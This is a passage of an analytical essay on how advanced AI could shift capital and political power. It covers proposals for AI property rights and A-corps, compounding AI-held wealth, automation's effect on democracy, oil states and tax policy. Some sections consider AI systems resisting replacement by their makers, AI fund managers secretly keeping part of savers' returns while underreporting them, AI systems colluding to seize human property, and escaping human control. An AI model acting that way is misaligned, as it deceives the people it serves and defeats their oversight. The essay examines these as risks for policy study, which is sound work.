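| Arrangement | Who holds title | What the AI system controls |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with access to a company's account | The company | Spending within limits the company sets |
| Company that follows an AI system's proposals | The company, and people through its shares | Nearly everything, until its directors object |
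| Wallet to which only the agent has the key | Not the agent | All the money in it |
| A-corp (proposed) | The A-corp, and people through their ownership of it | Day-to-day business, without continuous oversight |
| AI system with property rights (proposed) | The AI system | Everything it owns |

Owners of an A-corp could take its assets as dividends and close it down. But Arbel and colleagues note that owners of a successful one might prefer to pay its AI managers a kind of salary by letting them use some of the assets for their own goals. Companies give human executives shares for similar reasons. Capital could begin to pass to AI systems in this way, with the owners' consent and to their benefit, well before any legislature granted AI systems rights.

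Arbel and colleagues respond to the worry that A-corps would hasten disempowerment by arguing that, without them, the returns from automation might go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could also tax A-corps, license them or ban them from critical industries. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the present arrangement keeps capital widely spread. It is less convincing about control, because a court may know which owner to sue while the owner still doesn't understand what her A-corp is doing. The government remedies also depend on voters keeping enough power to impose them.

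### The case for giving AI systems property

Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems own property outright, make contracts and sue people who harm them. They argue that this would make people safer. They assume that companies will build capable AI systems whose goals partly conflict with ours, because nobody knows how to prevent such conflicts. A company will want to replace such a system with a more obedient one, which the system will have reason to resist. They model this conflict as a simple game with illustrative numbers.

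| | AI system attacks | AI system leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | Each side gets 1,000 | People get 5,000, AI gets 0 |
| People leave the AI system alone | People get 0, AI gets 5,000 | Each side gets 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. A promise of peace wouldn't help, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

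Courts can enforce small bargains, though. People might give an AI system computing power in exchange for a vaccine, and each side might gain 3 units. After 1,667 such deals, each side has gained more than the 5,000 units it could have won by attacking, and trade can continue. The AI system needs property rights because a contract is worthless to it if people can confiscate what it earns.

This peace is more fragile than it looks. If either side expects the other to attack, attacking earns it 1,000 while trading earns nothing, so fear alone could start a conflict. The model also counts a gain in twenty years the same as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean that more deals are needed, but that is true only if deals are frequent. For a party that discounts the future at 5% a year, trade is worth more than the 5,000 from an attack only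 if it brings in over 250 a year, which takes at least 84 deals. With fewer deals a year, trade would be worth less than an attack, however long it went on.

There is some evidence that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases both sides could keep producing things the other wanted.

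People could sell AI systems land, energy and chips for a while, but Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this gives AI systems a reason for peace only until the resources have been sold. After that, people are safe only if their labour is still worth buying. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could preserve the value of human labour for a long time, even once AI systems are better at everything. They accept that this would not hold if AI systems ran short of something people need to live, such as energy. Trade could therefore protect people least once they had sold most of their capital.

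AI systems might also use their earnings to become strong enough to attack people with little loss to themselves. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. For instance, the law could require AI systems to disclose how they use their computing power, and forbid them to invest in weapons and political influence or to improve themselves without human oversight. Courts would base penalties on how much a violation helped the system escape control, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. People could also prepare to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt AI systems more than people.

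Salib and Goldstein argue that, at worst, AI rights would delay a conflict that was coming anyway, although they concede that the delay could make a later defeat more certain. This defence depends on their view that conflict is practically assured without rights. If companies can control AI systems by other means, then granting those systems property gives up capital for a peace that people would have had anyway.

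Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* makes an economic case for the same rights. It compares AI systems that can't keep their earnings to serfs, who had little reason to work hard or invent anything. One study it cites found that abolishing serfdom in Russia raised industrial output by 39% to 86%. AI systems with rights could also choose the work that paid best, whereas a company might keep an AI system capable of brilliant research answering customers' questions, or refuse to let it work for a rival.

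The comparison with serfs holds only if AI systems have goals of their own and hold back effort when they can't pursue them. If a company can train a system to do its best regardless, the company gains nothing by paying it. Windfall Trust argues that AI systems already adapt their work to suit their goals, but we can't infer from this how much output their owners lose.

The post argues that even if AI systems ended up with half of all resources, people would gain once faster growth had made the total more than twice what it would otherwise have been. If rights raised growth from 3% to 5% a year, people would be worse off for about 36 years and better off afterwards. If AI systems took nine tenths, the wait would be about 120 years. And if their share kept rising, the date when people began to gain could keep getting later.

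### How quickly AI-held capital could overtake

Suppose AI systems start with title to 1% of all capital. That share rises only if AI-held capital compounds faster than human-held capital.

| Growth of AI-held capital | Growth of human-held capital | Time until AI systems hold half | Human-held capital by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 10% a year | 53 years | About 150 times the start |
| 100% | 50% | 16 years | About 650 times |
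| 10% | 4% | 82 years | About 25 times |
| 10% | 10% | Never | Keeps growing |

In the first row, the ratio of AI-held to human-held capital grows about 9% each year, since 1.20 divided by 1.10 is about 1.09. The ratio has to become 99 times as large for the two to be equal, which takes 53 years. In the second row, the ratio grows by a third each year, so this takes 16 years.

In each of these cases, people who own capital grow much richer, provided that the law protects their capital and the prices of essentials don't rise just as fast. The table therefore shows people losing economic power relative to AI systems. The AI systems' share would keep rising past the halfway mark, which is not a special threshold. At the growth rates in the first row, they would hold about 90% after another 25 years.

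AI systems can overtake people in wealth even if both earn the same return on their investments. In the third row, everyone earns 10%, but people spend 60% of their returns while AI systems reinvest everything. Patient human savers would overtake impatient ones in the same way. An AI system has no children or retirement to pay for, but it might still use up resources in pursuing its goals, which would slow the growth of its wealth just as spending does for a family.

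Wages could speed up the transfer. An AI system that could sell its work and keep the pay would receive money from people as well as returns on its own investments. If 2% of human-held capital passed to AI systems this way every year, they would hold half of all capital in about 34 years, even if people and AI systems earned the same return on their capital and reinvested all of it.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that capital will almost inevitably pass to AI systems. The best returns would go to AI systems instructed to seek them, he says, so if AI systems can own capital, they will end up controlling all of it. But this doesn't show that AI systems would keep those returns, or that people couldn't match them. An AI system that earns the best returns for a pension fund enriches the fund's members, and if everyone can hire equally good systems, everyone can earn the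 same returns. AI-held capital would grow faster than people's only if AI systems keep part of what they earn for others, have access to investments that people don't, or save more. They would very likely save more if they own anything at all, since most people want to spend some of their money.

### How human owners could lose what they have

People could lose their capital in several ways, some of them quite ordinary, and the growth rates in a table don't account for these losses.

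Dilution is one way capital could pass from people to AI systems. Suppose a pension fund owns 1% of a company worth $10 billion, and the company doubles its number of shares to finance an expansion. If AI-controlled investors pay full price for the new shares, the company is now worth $20 billion, and the fund's stake is still worth $100 million. The fund has lost half its voting power but no money. If the company's AI managers instead sell the new shares to their allies at half price, the stake falls to $75 million. Company law often protects shareholders against this kind of deal, but only if they notice it and can persuade a court.

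Other assets could lose value because their customers have become poor. A shopping centre that collects $800,000 a year in rent is worth $10 million to investors who want an 8% return. If its customers lose their wages and the rent falls to $300,000, it is worth $3.75 million. If investors can also earn 20% on automated factories, they will pay only $1.5 million for it. An owner with a $5 million mortgage would lose their entire stake. People who own houses, shops and restaurants are more exposed to this than people who own data centres, so wealth could pass from the first group to the second, as well as to AI systems.

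AI managers could also keep part of what they earn for savers. If $100,000 grows at 12% a year for 30 years, it becomes about $3 million. If an AI manager reports only 10% and puts the rest towards its own aims, the saver receives about $1.7 million. She has 17 times what she invested and may be satisfied, although more than 40% of the money is missing. Human fund managers can take as much in fees, but savers can see those fees and compare them with those of other funds. With an AI manager, savers would need an independent way to find out what it could have earned. Another AI system might provide this, as long as the two systems didn't cooperate against the savers.

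Finally, AI systems could take what people own. Mowshowitz expects this to happen if people aren't otherwise losing their wealth fast enough. AI systems could agree to respect each other's property while seizing humans' property, and he notes that groups with a lot of wealth and little power have often had their property seized.

Whoever has the power to seize property may gain by doing so, even when secure property benefits the country as a whole. Salib and Goldstein describe a good example, although they use it to make a different point. In early modern Portugal, the Inquisition targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and took all their assets, which it used to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business there because they couldn't recover loans from people in prison. The seizures hurt Portugal's trade, but they continued because the king and the nobility could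 do little to stop the church.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) combines some of these losses in a story that ends with nearly everyone dead, though nobody intends it. The story is offered as a possibility to avoid. In the story, humanoid robots become common from 2027, and many people come to regard them as friends. By the end of the decade, people widely debate whether robots are sentient, and more and more jurisdictions give certain robots the same rights as people. Some countries ban owning intelligent robots as a form of slavery.

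In one scenario, fleets of unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons in 2030. They pledge to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They soon do almost all valuable work and become the main consumers as well as the main producers. The only people who still matter to the economy are the tiny fraction who own robots in places that allow it. Covering farmland with solar panels then becomes more profitable than growing food, and most people starve within a few years.

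The most plausible part of this story is that people grant title voluntarily, out of sympathy and a sense of justice. Robots that promise their wages to charity don't look like a threat. The ending, in which nearly everyone starves, is harder to explain, because people own the farmland at the start, and a family that still owned a field could grow its own food instead of leasing the land out. For that ending to happen, landowners must first have sold their land, lost it to debt or taxes, or become unable to enforce their title. Critch and Tsimerman don't say which of these happens. People without land or savings could starve much sooner, because they would have to buy food and might not be able to afford it.

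### Whether property rights would last

Trammell and Patel's forecast of growing inequality assumes that today's fortunes will last into a time when families might own whole galaxies. Mowshowitz agrees that their conclusion follows from their assumptions, but objects that they leave several of the most important ones unstated. He says they also assume that people will remain the main holders of capital, invest sensibly in a world of far more capable minds, and have their claims respected however large they are. He thinks all of this is unlikely, and quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on such claims to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

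Trammell and Patel's essay can be read as a forecast of who would own what if property rights last. The objection then fails, because such a forecast doesn't have to take a position on whether they will. But anyone who hopes to live off shares after losing her wages needs property rights to last, and the forecast gives her no reason to expect that.

Mowshowitz argues that if AI systems can't own property, they will find it hard to do business and the system of property may stop working, but if they can, they will end up with the capital. The A-corps proposal is meant to avoid both outcomes by having AI systems do business through companies that people own. It works only to the extent that the owners can still tell whether the companies' managers are working for them.

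The opposing view is that a shrinking share of wealth needn't hurt anyone. As industry grew in Europe, many aristocrats came to own a much smaller part of their country's wealth while living better than their grandparents had. They bought what the new factories made, and some invested in the factories. If trade is free and the law is stable, human owners could do the same in an economy that AI systems dominate. Mowshowitz himself says he would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth while others owned galaxies, provided the political system was stable enough for him to enjoy it.

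People who hold this view also argue that letting AI systems own property would reduce the threat of seizure. According to Mowshowitz, Guive Assadi has suggested giving AI systems property so that they have a stake in the legal system. Arbel and colleagues similarly expect that many A-corps, all profiting from trade, would act together against any that broke the rules. An AI system that owned a factory would have reason to support courts that protect factories, and the same courts would protect human shareholders.

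Shared property laws protect people best if AI systems can't easily separate human property from their own. If a pension fund and an AI system own shares in the same company under the same law, it is hard to take the fund's shares without alarming the AI system. If people mostly own land and houses while AI systems mostly own data centres, a new law could confiscate the land and leave the data centres alone. Owners have often defended their own property while taking other people's. AI systems would also have to disagree enough that some of them gained by protecting people, which is less likely if most are copies of a few models with similar goals.

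The history of aristocrats supports both sides. British landowners kept most of their estates while their share of national wealth fell, but they also kept their seats in Parliament for most of that time. Russian landowners also had legal title, but they lost their estates in 1917, when the state that had protected them collapsed.

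## What happens to political power when states and firms no longer need workers

British landowners sat in Parliament, where they could defend their estates. Most other people lacked that protection and got the vote only in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. If they got it because employers and governments needed them, people may find the vote harder to keep once AI can replace them.

Apart from their spending and savings, people can withhold several things that others need.

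| What people can withhold | Who needs it | What AI would have to do to make the threat empty |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Employers | Do the whole job, using machines that are already installed |
| Taxes | Governments | Generate enough taxable profit to pay for the state |
| Compliance with laws | Governments | Detect and punish disobedience without help from the public |
| Military and police service | Governments | Fight and keep order, and supply and repair the machines that do so |

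Taxes give people leverage mostly because they give the government an interest in people earning a lot. This leverage doesn't depend on refusing to pay, which few workers could do because employers usually deduct income tax from their wages. Soldiers have more direct leverage. In Germany in 1918 and 1919, army units revolted as the economy collapsed, and the old elite accepted democracy to avoid a revolution.

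These forms of leverage might not disappear at the same time. A government might be able to fund itself with taxes from AI companies long before machines could police a city. In the meantime, people whose strikes no longer mattered might still be safe, because the police and soldiers would be people like them.

### How dockworkers won limits on automation

On 1 October 2024, the International Longshoremen's Association closed American ports from Maine to Texas in its first strike on that scale since 1977. It suspended the strike two days later, after employers offered a pay rise of about 62% over six years. The two sides then negotiated over machinery, and in February 2025 almost 99% of voting members approved the resulting contract. The contract runs until September 2030 and keeps a ban on fully automated equipment, but it allows employers to bring in partly automated equipment only with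 protections for workers' jobs.

Machines could already do much of this work, and terminals in Rotterdam and Long Beach had used automated equipment to move containers for years. But the equipment takes years to install, and the employers had ships waiting that week. If a strike costs a port and its customers $10 million a day, a month-long strike costs $300 million, and machines that will arrive in four years don't reduce that cost. Once the machines are running, the same strike might cost almost nothing.

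The dockworkers therefore used their remaining leverage to delay the machines that would remove it. They will have to bargain again in 2030, when employers may have more ways to move cargo without them. They also had political support from Donald Trump, who publicly took their side on automation in December 2024 as president-elect. The contract is good evidence that workers can limit automation while employers need them, but it doesn't show that the dockworkers could have done so without political support.

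Few workers can do as much damage by striking as dockworkers can. When a port closes, factories and shops far away run short of goods within weeks. A strike by junior analysts at a bank would cause much less trouble, even if AI couldn't yet do their jobs.

### Why elites extended the vote

Threats of disorder may also have won poorer people the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that European elites gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them because the elites feared revolution. In their account, promises of redistribution couldn't prevent one, because everyone knew the elites might break them once the danger had passed. The vote gave poorer people the power to keep redistribution going.

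A numerical example shows how their model works. Suppose four fifths of the population earn $10,000 a year and the other fifth, the elite, earn $110,000, so the average is $30,000. The government can tax income at up to 40% before people move their work out of its reach, and it shares the revenue equally. At that rate, a poor person ends up with $18,000. If the poor revolt, they take over the economy but destroy 60% of it, which leaves each of them with $15,000 a year.

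The poor can organise a revolt only in some years. In those years, the elite can prevent one by paying benefits that raise their income from $10,000 to $18,000, then stop when the threat passes. If the threat arises in one year out of four, a poor person can expect an average of $12,000 a year, which is less than a revolt would bring. Only giving the poor the vote, which would secure them $18,000 every year, will then prevent a revolt. But if the threat arises in three years out of four, benefits alone raise the average to $16,000, which is enough to prevent a revolt, and the elite can keep its monopoly on power.

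Workers who are always ready to revolt are therefore less likely to get the vote than workers who are only occasionally ready to. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, set up a welfare state without real democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote. Germany's example also shows that people can receive generous benefits without having much power.

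AI could change these numbers in two ways. If fighting automated security forces left only a fifth of the economy intact, each rebel would get $7,500, less than the $10,000 a poor person already earns, so the elite could safely offer nothing. But if automation also cut poor people's earnings to $5,000 while the average stayed at $30,000, revolt would become attractive again. A government that relied on force would therefore need machines that deterred revolt more than the lower wages encouraged it.

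Acemoglu and Robinson support their account with British history. When Earl Grey, the prime minister, introduced electoral reform in 1831, he told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% by 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900. The Gini coefficient for incomes in England and Wales fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901, although the figures for that period are not very reliable.

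Grey's speech is weaker evidence than it seems, because he and his allies had wanted limited reform long before. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) tested whether fear changed people's votes. In 1830 and 1831, farm labourers rioted across the English countryside, and many smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. Britain held general elections shortly before and after the worst of the riots, and the second was in effect a referendum on reform.

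Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many happened within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They then compared these counts with the number of seats reformers won in 1831, allowing for the number they had won in 1830. The riots account for about half of the reformers' gains in the most cautious estimates and all of them in others. The riots don't predict the 1830 result, so the rioters hadn't simply chosen places that already favoured reform. The riots spread along the roads from a village in Kent, so Aidt and Franck could use travel time from that village to separate the effect of the riots from that of local politics.

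This is good evidence that fear helped bring about reform, but the rioters gained little from it. The Great Reform Act of 1832 raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. The new voters were somewhat richer than the farm labourers who had rioted, and the labourers still couldn't vote.

Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, report similar effects of credible threats elsewhere in Europe and in Africa. But Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2021), in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, argue that Britain's 1832 reform was part of a wider effort to limit the power of the Crown, and that Parliament was then willing to pay for professional police. On this view, reform made the state better at repression. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves say that British women got the vote mostly because attitudes changed,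 although they add that women's suffrage did little to redistribute money from rich to poor. Threats were therefore an important cause of democracy, but not the only one.

### Whether democracy could go into reverse

In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) draws on Acemoglu and Robinson's later work to ask what automation would do to democracy. Industrialisation gave elites less to fear from voters. A car factory is harder to divide up than a landed estate, and its owners can threaten to build the next one abroad. Employers also benefited from some of what voters wanted, such as free schools. Refusing reform also became riskier for elites, because workers lived together in cities, armies needed huge numbers of men, and a disturbance in one place could hold up factories in many others.

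Garfinkel thinks widespread automation would undo much of this. Strikes and refusals to serve would no longer matter, and machines could break up protests. Elites would also have more to lose from elections. Most voters might live on welfare payments and see that the rich had done nothing to earn their income. They could demand far more redistribution without damaging the economy, because people would no longer need to be paid well to keep it running. Schooling for ordinary people would no longer help the rich.

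Garfinkel points out that democracy has been common for only about 200 of the 5,000 years since the first states. Some ancient Greek cities were close to democratic for a couple of centuries before the trend reversed. He would bet on a major decline in democracy, though he says nobody can be confident about it. The historical part of his case is thin. He lists some trends that ended after a few centuries, such as witch-hunting, and others that lasted, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, but he doesn't count how often each outcome happens.

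Explaining why elites gave people the vote doesn't show that they could take it back. Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that they can't, arguing that it is hard to exclude people again once they have the vote and have formed parties. But France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, then took it away from 2.8 million of them with new restrictions in 1850. Louis Napoleon seized power the following year. If people lost their economic leverage, excluding them would be easier, but somebody would still have to defy the courts and the elected government, and get armed forces to cooperate.

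### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes a decline that could start well before machines can do everything, and without a coup. Drago and Laine expect companies to replace office staff from the bottom up. If an AI system can do a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs, most firms won't dismiss their junior staff straight away, but they will hire fewer of them. As the systems improve, hiring stops, and a recession or a bad quarter gives managers a reason to lay off the junior staff who remain. Middle managers go next, then senior ones, until only the top executives are left. A few firms might eventually replace them too, though Drago and Laine call this stage speculative.

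If replacement happens in this order, workers will find it hard to resist. People whom a firm never hired can't go on strike against it, and by the time the firm starts to dismiss experienced staff, they have fewer colleagues who could walk out with them. The dockworkers were stronger because they bargained while the ports still employed large numbers of them. Drago and Laine expect replacement to go faster in some jobs than in others, and list regulation, high costs and union pressure among the things that could slow it.

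The "curse" is a change in what governments and firms gain by treating people well. A government that relies on taxing its citizens has reason to educate them, build roads and keep the courts fair, because these raise their earnings. Suppose a child's schooling costs the state $150,000 and raises her lifetime earnings by $600,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the state gets back $180,000, a gain of $30,000. If AI reduces the extra earnings to $60,000, the state gets back only $18,000 and loses $132,000. It might still pay for the school because voters want it to, but it would no longer have a financial reason to.

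Drago and Laine use this to answer people who expect some jobs to survive because customers want a human. Parents may well prefer human teachers, but somebody has to fund the schools. Competition between countries also discourages governments from funding them, since a government that spends its AI revenue on its citizens may fall behind one that spends it on more computing power.

They also cite work by McInnes and colleagues on how weapons affected the distribution of power in the ancient world. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons from chariots, and that elite ruled. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power spread more widely. An army of machines could concentrate power, as bronze did, if only a few people could afford or command one.

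The argument makes a stronger case about what governments would gain than about what they would do. Governments already spend a lot on people who will never repay it in taxes, such as severely disabled people, because voters demand it and many officials think it is right. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions matter, but they expect material incentives to win in the long run. They treat oil-rich countries as the closest existing example.

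### What oil states show

A rentier state gets its revenue from a resource rather than from taxing its citizens' work. Drago and Laine expect AI to turn other governments into something similar. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They say oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They propose using such figures as a warning sign. But Norway and Congo have similar figures despite being very different countries, so the share of revenue alone is a poor guide to how a government will treat its people.

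Cross-country research at first found a strong link between oil and dictatorship. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that exported more oil were more authoritarian, even outside the Middle East and after allowing for other differences. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports didn't. He suggested three reasons: oil money lets governments keep taxes low and buy support, it pays for security forces, and it makes countries richer without moving people into the industrial and service jobs that help them organise. All three could also apply to revenue from AI.

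A serious weakness of comparisons like this is that a country may have been a dictatorship for reasons unrelated to oil, and dictators may be keener to pump it or less able to develop other industries. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. This removes the effect of fixed differences between countries, such as geography or an old tradition of strong rulers. They found no evidence that relying more on resources makes a country more authoritarian.

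Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that the effect of oil on democracy has changed. Foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in developing countries until the upheavals of the 1970s, after which governments captured much more of it. Using the same data, Andersen and Ross found that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the earlier period, but that oil has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980.

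Their explanation fits the theory better than a constant effect would, because oil money can free a government from relying on taxes only if the government receives it. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from what researchers measure. Oil could keep dictatorships from becoming democracies without making existing democracies less democratic, and researchers who score every country on a single scale can miss this. Ross says in a review of the research that many puzzles remain unresolved. The evidence supports a real effect in recent decades, probably strongest in existing dictatorships.

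Dictators with similar oil income have also treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had the same ruler from the 1970s until after 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the infant mortality rate fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's government needed to prevent a revolt even though it did not need its people's taxes.

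Drago and Laine don't expect AI-rich dictators to face this pressure, because AI would help them spot opponents early and drones could defeat an uprising. They also doubt that such concessions last, since a ruler who no longer feels threatened can take them back. If machines can keep order, the comparison with oil states understates the danger, because an oil-rich ruler still needs soldiers, engineers and officials, any of whom might turn against him.

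Norway is the main example of oil wealth that did no political harm. According to Drago and Laine, its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Steinar Holden, a Norwegian economist they quote, points out that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and an active press, long before it found oil. This fits a 2019 study, also cited by Drago and Laine, in which Masi and Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

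Several of the countries that lead in AI are established democracies, so Norway may be a better guide to their future than Equatorial Guinea. But if oil supplies 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, much of the rest still comes from taxing people's work and spending. Norway has shown that a democracy can manage a windfall while it still needs its workers, but no country has yet tested what happens once a government no longer needs them.

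Governments would also have less control over the source of AI revenue than over oil. A government that owns an oil field can hire another company to pump the oil, but one that depends on taxing AI companies can't easily replace them, and they may be able to move their business abroad. Some of the leverage that workers lose could therefore pass to these companies, and a government might neglect its people to please the firms that fund it, even if its officials would prefer not to.

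### Votes, laws and the ability to disrupt

Pensioners are a common counterexample to the claim that people lose political power when their work is no longer needed. Most of them no longer work, yet rich democracies pay them large sums that politicians are afraid to cut. They have this power because they vote, and a vote counts the same however little the voter produces. If automation put everyone in the same position as pensioners, people could still elect governments that looked after them.

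This reply assumes that the people who control force obey the winners of elections. Police officers and soldiers have good reasons to defend pensions, since they expect to draw one and many have parents who already do. Machines have no pensions or parents to protect, and would carry out orders from whoever could give them.

Pensioners also depend on other people's work more than the comparison suggests. Payroll taxes fund Social Security in the United States, and Drago and Laine cite a projection that its reserves will run out in 2033. Falling wages would bring that date forward. Workers accept paying for other people's pensions partly because they hope to receive their own. If nearly everyone lived on state payments, the money would have to come from a small group of owners who would never need such payments.

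Trammell and Patel think that democracy could survive full automation and that, if it did, redistribution would become easier. Governments now have to let people keep much of their earnings to encourage them to work hard and start businesses. Once machines do the work, taxes can't discourage people from working, though they can still discourage saving, which would matter more than it does now. Voters also tend to see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages.

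Garfinkel starts from almost the same facts but concludes the opposite. If voters can take much more from the rich with little harm to the economy, the rich have a stronger reason to prevent them from voting. Both views could be right at different times. A democracy that still controlled its police and army could redistribute quickly, before owners could stop it, but owners who already controlled automated forces would have strong reason to act first. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that a ruling elite with a robotic army could put down a revolution without any popular support.

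Trammell and Patel respond to the loss of economic leverage by arguing that power can come from being "necessary for production" or from being "sufficient for destruction". People might keep the second kind after losing the first. For instance, AI could make it easier for a disgruntled worker to engineer a virus and demand $100,000 a year for not releasing it. Trammell and Patel don't recommend this, but they think a society could find a way to give everyone enough disruptive power to demand a say in its laws, though not enough to cause a global catastrophe. They compare this to going to the gym. Physical work used to keep people fit as a side effect, and now that machines do most of it, people have to exercise on purpose.

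The rioting labourers of 1830 show that disruption can work. They had hardly any power as workers, but they frightened voters by destroying property. The government put down the riots by force, though, and other people got the vote. Disruption also tends to favour whoever is most reckless. A strike needs thousands of people to agree, so it usually reflects something that many of them want, while one person with a virus can demand something nobody else wants. Threats like that would give a government a strong case for watching everyone closely, and the same surveillance would help it stop ordinary protests.

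Trammell and Patel's proposal therefore requires ordinary people to keep some means of disruption that the state can't easily detect or suppress, but won't feel forced to remove. They don't say what this would be. Drago and Laine would rather build technology that keeps people economically useful, but Trammell and Patel think it is hopeless to try to keep human labour essential forever. If Trammell and Patel are right, and nobody finds a safe way to distribute disruptive power, people will depend mainly on elected governments keeping control of the machines that enforce the law.

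Drago and Laine point out that replacing soldiers with machines could make a coup easier, because commanders would no longer need many people to go along with an order. It could also make a coup harder, because the machines' makers could build limits into their software. Drago and Laine don't know which effect would be stronger. A parliament could require military robots to refuse any order to arrest its members, but this would protect it only if it could check the software and stop the army's commanders from changing it.

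## What taxes and shared ownership could change

An elected government that kept control of its police and army would have plenty of income to share out. Suppose automation doubles an economy's output from 100 to 200 while wages fall from 60 to 20. Capital income rises from 40 to 180, and about 22% of it would replace the 40 that workers lost. Owners would keep 140, three and a half times what they had before.

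The tax rate needed depends on growth and on how much of workers' lost income the government tries to restore. If output stayed at 100 instead of doubling, owners would receive only 80, and replacing the 40 that workers lost would take half of that. If output doubled and the government restored workers' old 60% share, it would have to take 100 of the owners' 180, or 56%. Owners also have to spend some of their income replacing worn-out equipment. If that takes a sixth of the doubled output, the rate needed to replace the 40 rises from 22% to 27%.

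So there would be enough money, at least if output grows. The hard parts are collecting it from owners who can move their capital or stop saving, and making sure later governments keep paying it out.

### Taxing spending instead of wages

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood work out which taxes could replace those on wages. Wage taxes have a maximum yield because people work less as rates rise. In their model, that maximum as a share of output is

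s / (1 + ε × s)

where s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people respond to changes in take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, wage taxes can raise up to 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, but less than 10% when it is 10%. American governments currently collect about 25% of GDP from all taxes. Once the labour share fell below about 29%, no tax rate on wages could raise that much.

Korinek and Lockwood would shift the tax burden to consumption. They calculate that a 37.5% tax on all consumption would raise as much as all current American taxes combined. Equal payments to everyone would make the tax redistributive. With a 25% tax and average spending of $60,000 before tax, each person would receive $15,000. Someone who spends $20,000 would pay $5,000 in tax and gain $10,000 overall, while someone who spends $1 million would pay $250,000.

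Unlike a tax on investment income, a steady consumption tax doesn't discourage saving. Under a 25% consumption tax, $100 buys $80 worth of goods today. If a saver invests the $100 for a year and earns 10%, she can buy $88 worth, still 10% more. A 25% tax on her investment income would cut that return to 7.5%, and over 30 years her money would grow about 9-fold instead of 17-fold.

In theory, a country without wages could keep raising its consumption tax until everyone consumed nearly the same amount, and people would still save as much as before. But people would evade a very high tax or do more for themselves, for example by washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. Korinek and Lockwood therefore accept some tax on ordinary returns to capital as a second-best measure when consumption taxes reach their limit.

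A consumption tax also collects nothing from money that owners don't spend. If the owners in the opening example spend half of their 180, raising 40 from them requires a tax rate of 80%. If they spend only a fifth, or 36, no rate can raise 40 that year. Trammell and Patel reply that every invested dollar is eventually consumed, but they see a risk that rich people will put off spending until a later government lowers the tax. People who live on the payments need the money sooner than that.

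### Taxing capital and inheritances

Trammell and Patel would tax capital itself, at rates that rise steeply with wealth. They call a global tax of this kind "essentially the only way" to stop inequality from becoming extreme. They admit that taxing capital would slow growth more than it does today, because an automated economy grows by accumulating capital. Suppose capital earns 20% a year and owners reinvest 80% of that, so the economy grows by 16%. If a tax takes a quarter of the return and the people who receive the revenue spend it all, growth falls to 12%, and after 20 years the economy is about half the size it would have been without the tax.

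Taxing large inheritances should do less damage. People seem to care less about what their heirs receive than about what they can spend themselves, and Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting that around half of what people leave is money they didn't live long enough to use. Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances, subsidise small ones and perhaps give every newborn a "baby bonus". But an inheritance tax collects nothing until somebody dies, so the revenue would be delayed if people lived much longer. Trusts that never hand over their capital could also delay it, unless the law taxed them separately.

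They also suggest making rich people spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations must. This would stop the wealth of the most persistent savers from outgrowing everyone else's. It amounts to a 100% tax on saving above a certain level, though politicians wouldn't have to call it a tax.

### Where the capital could go

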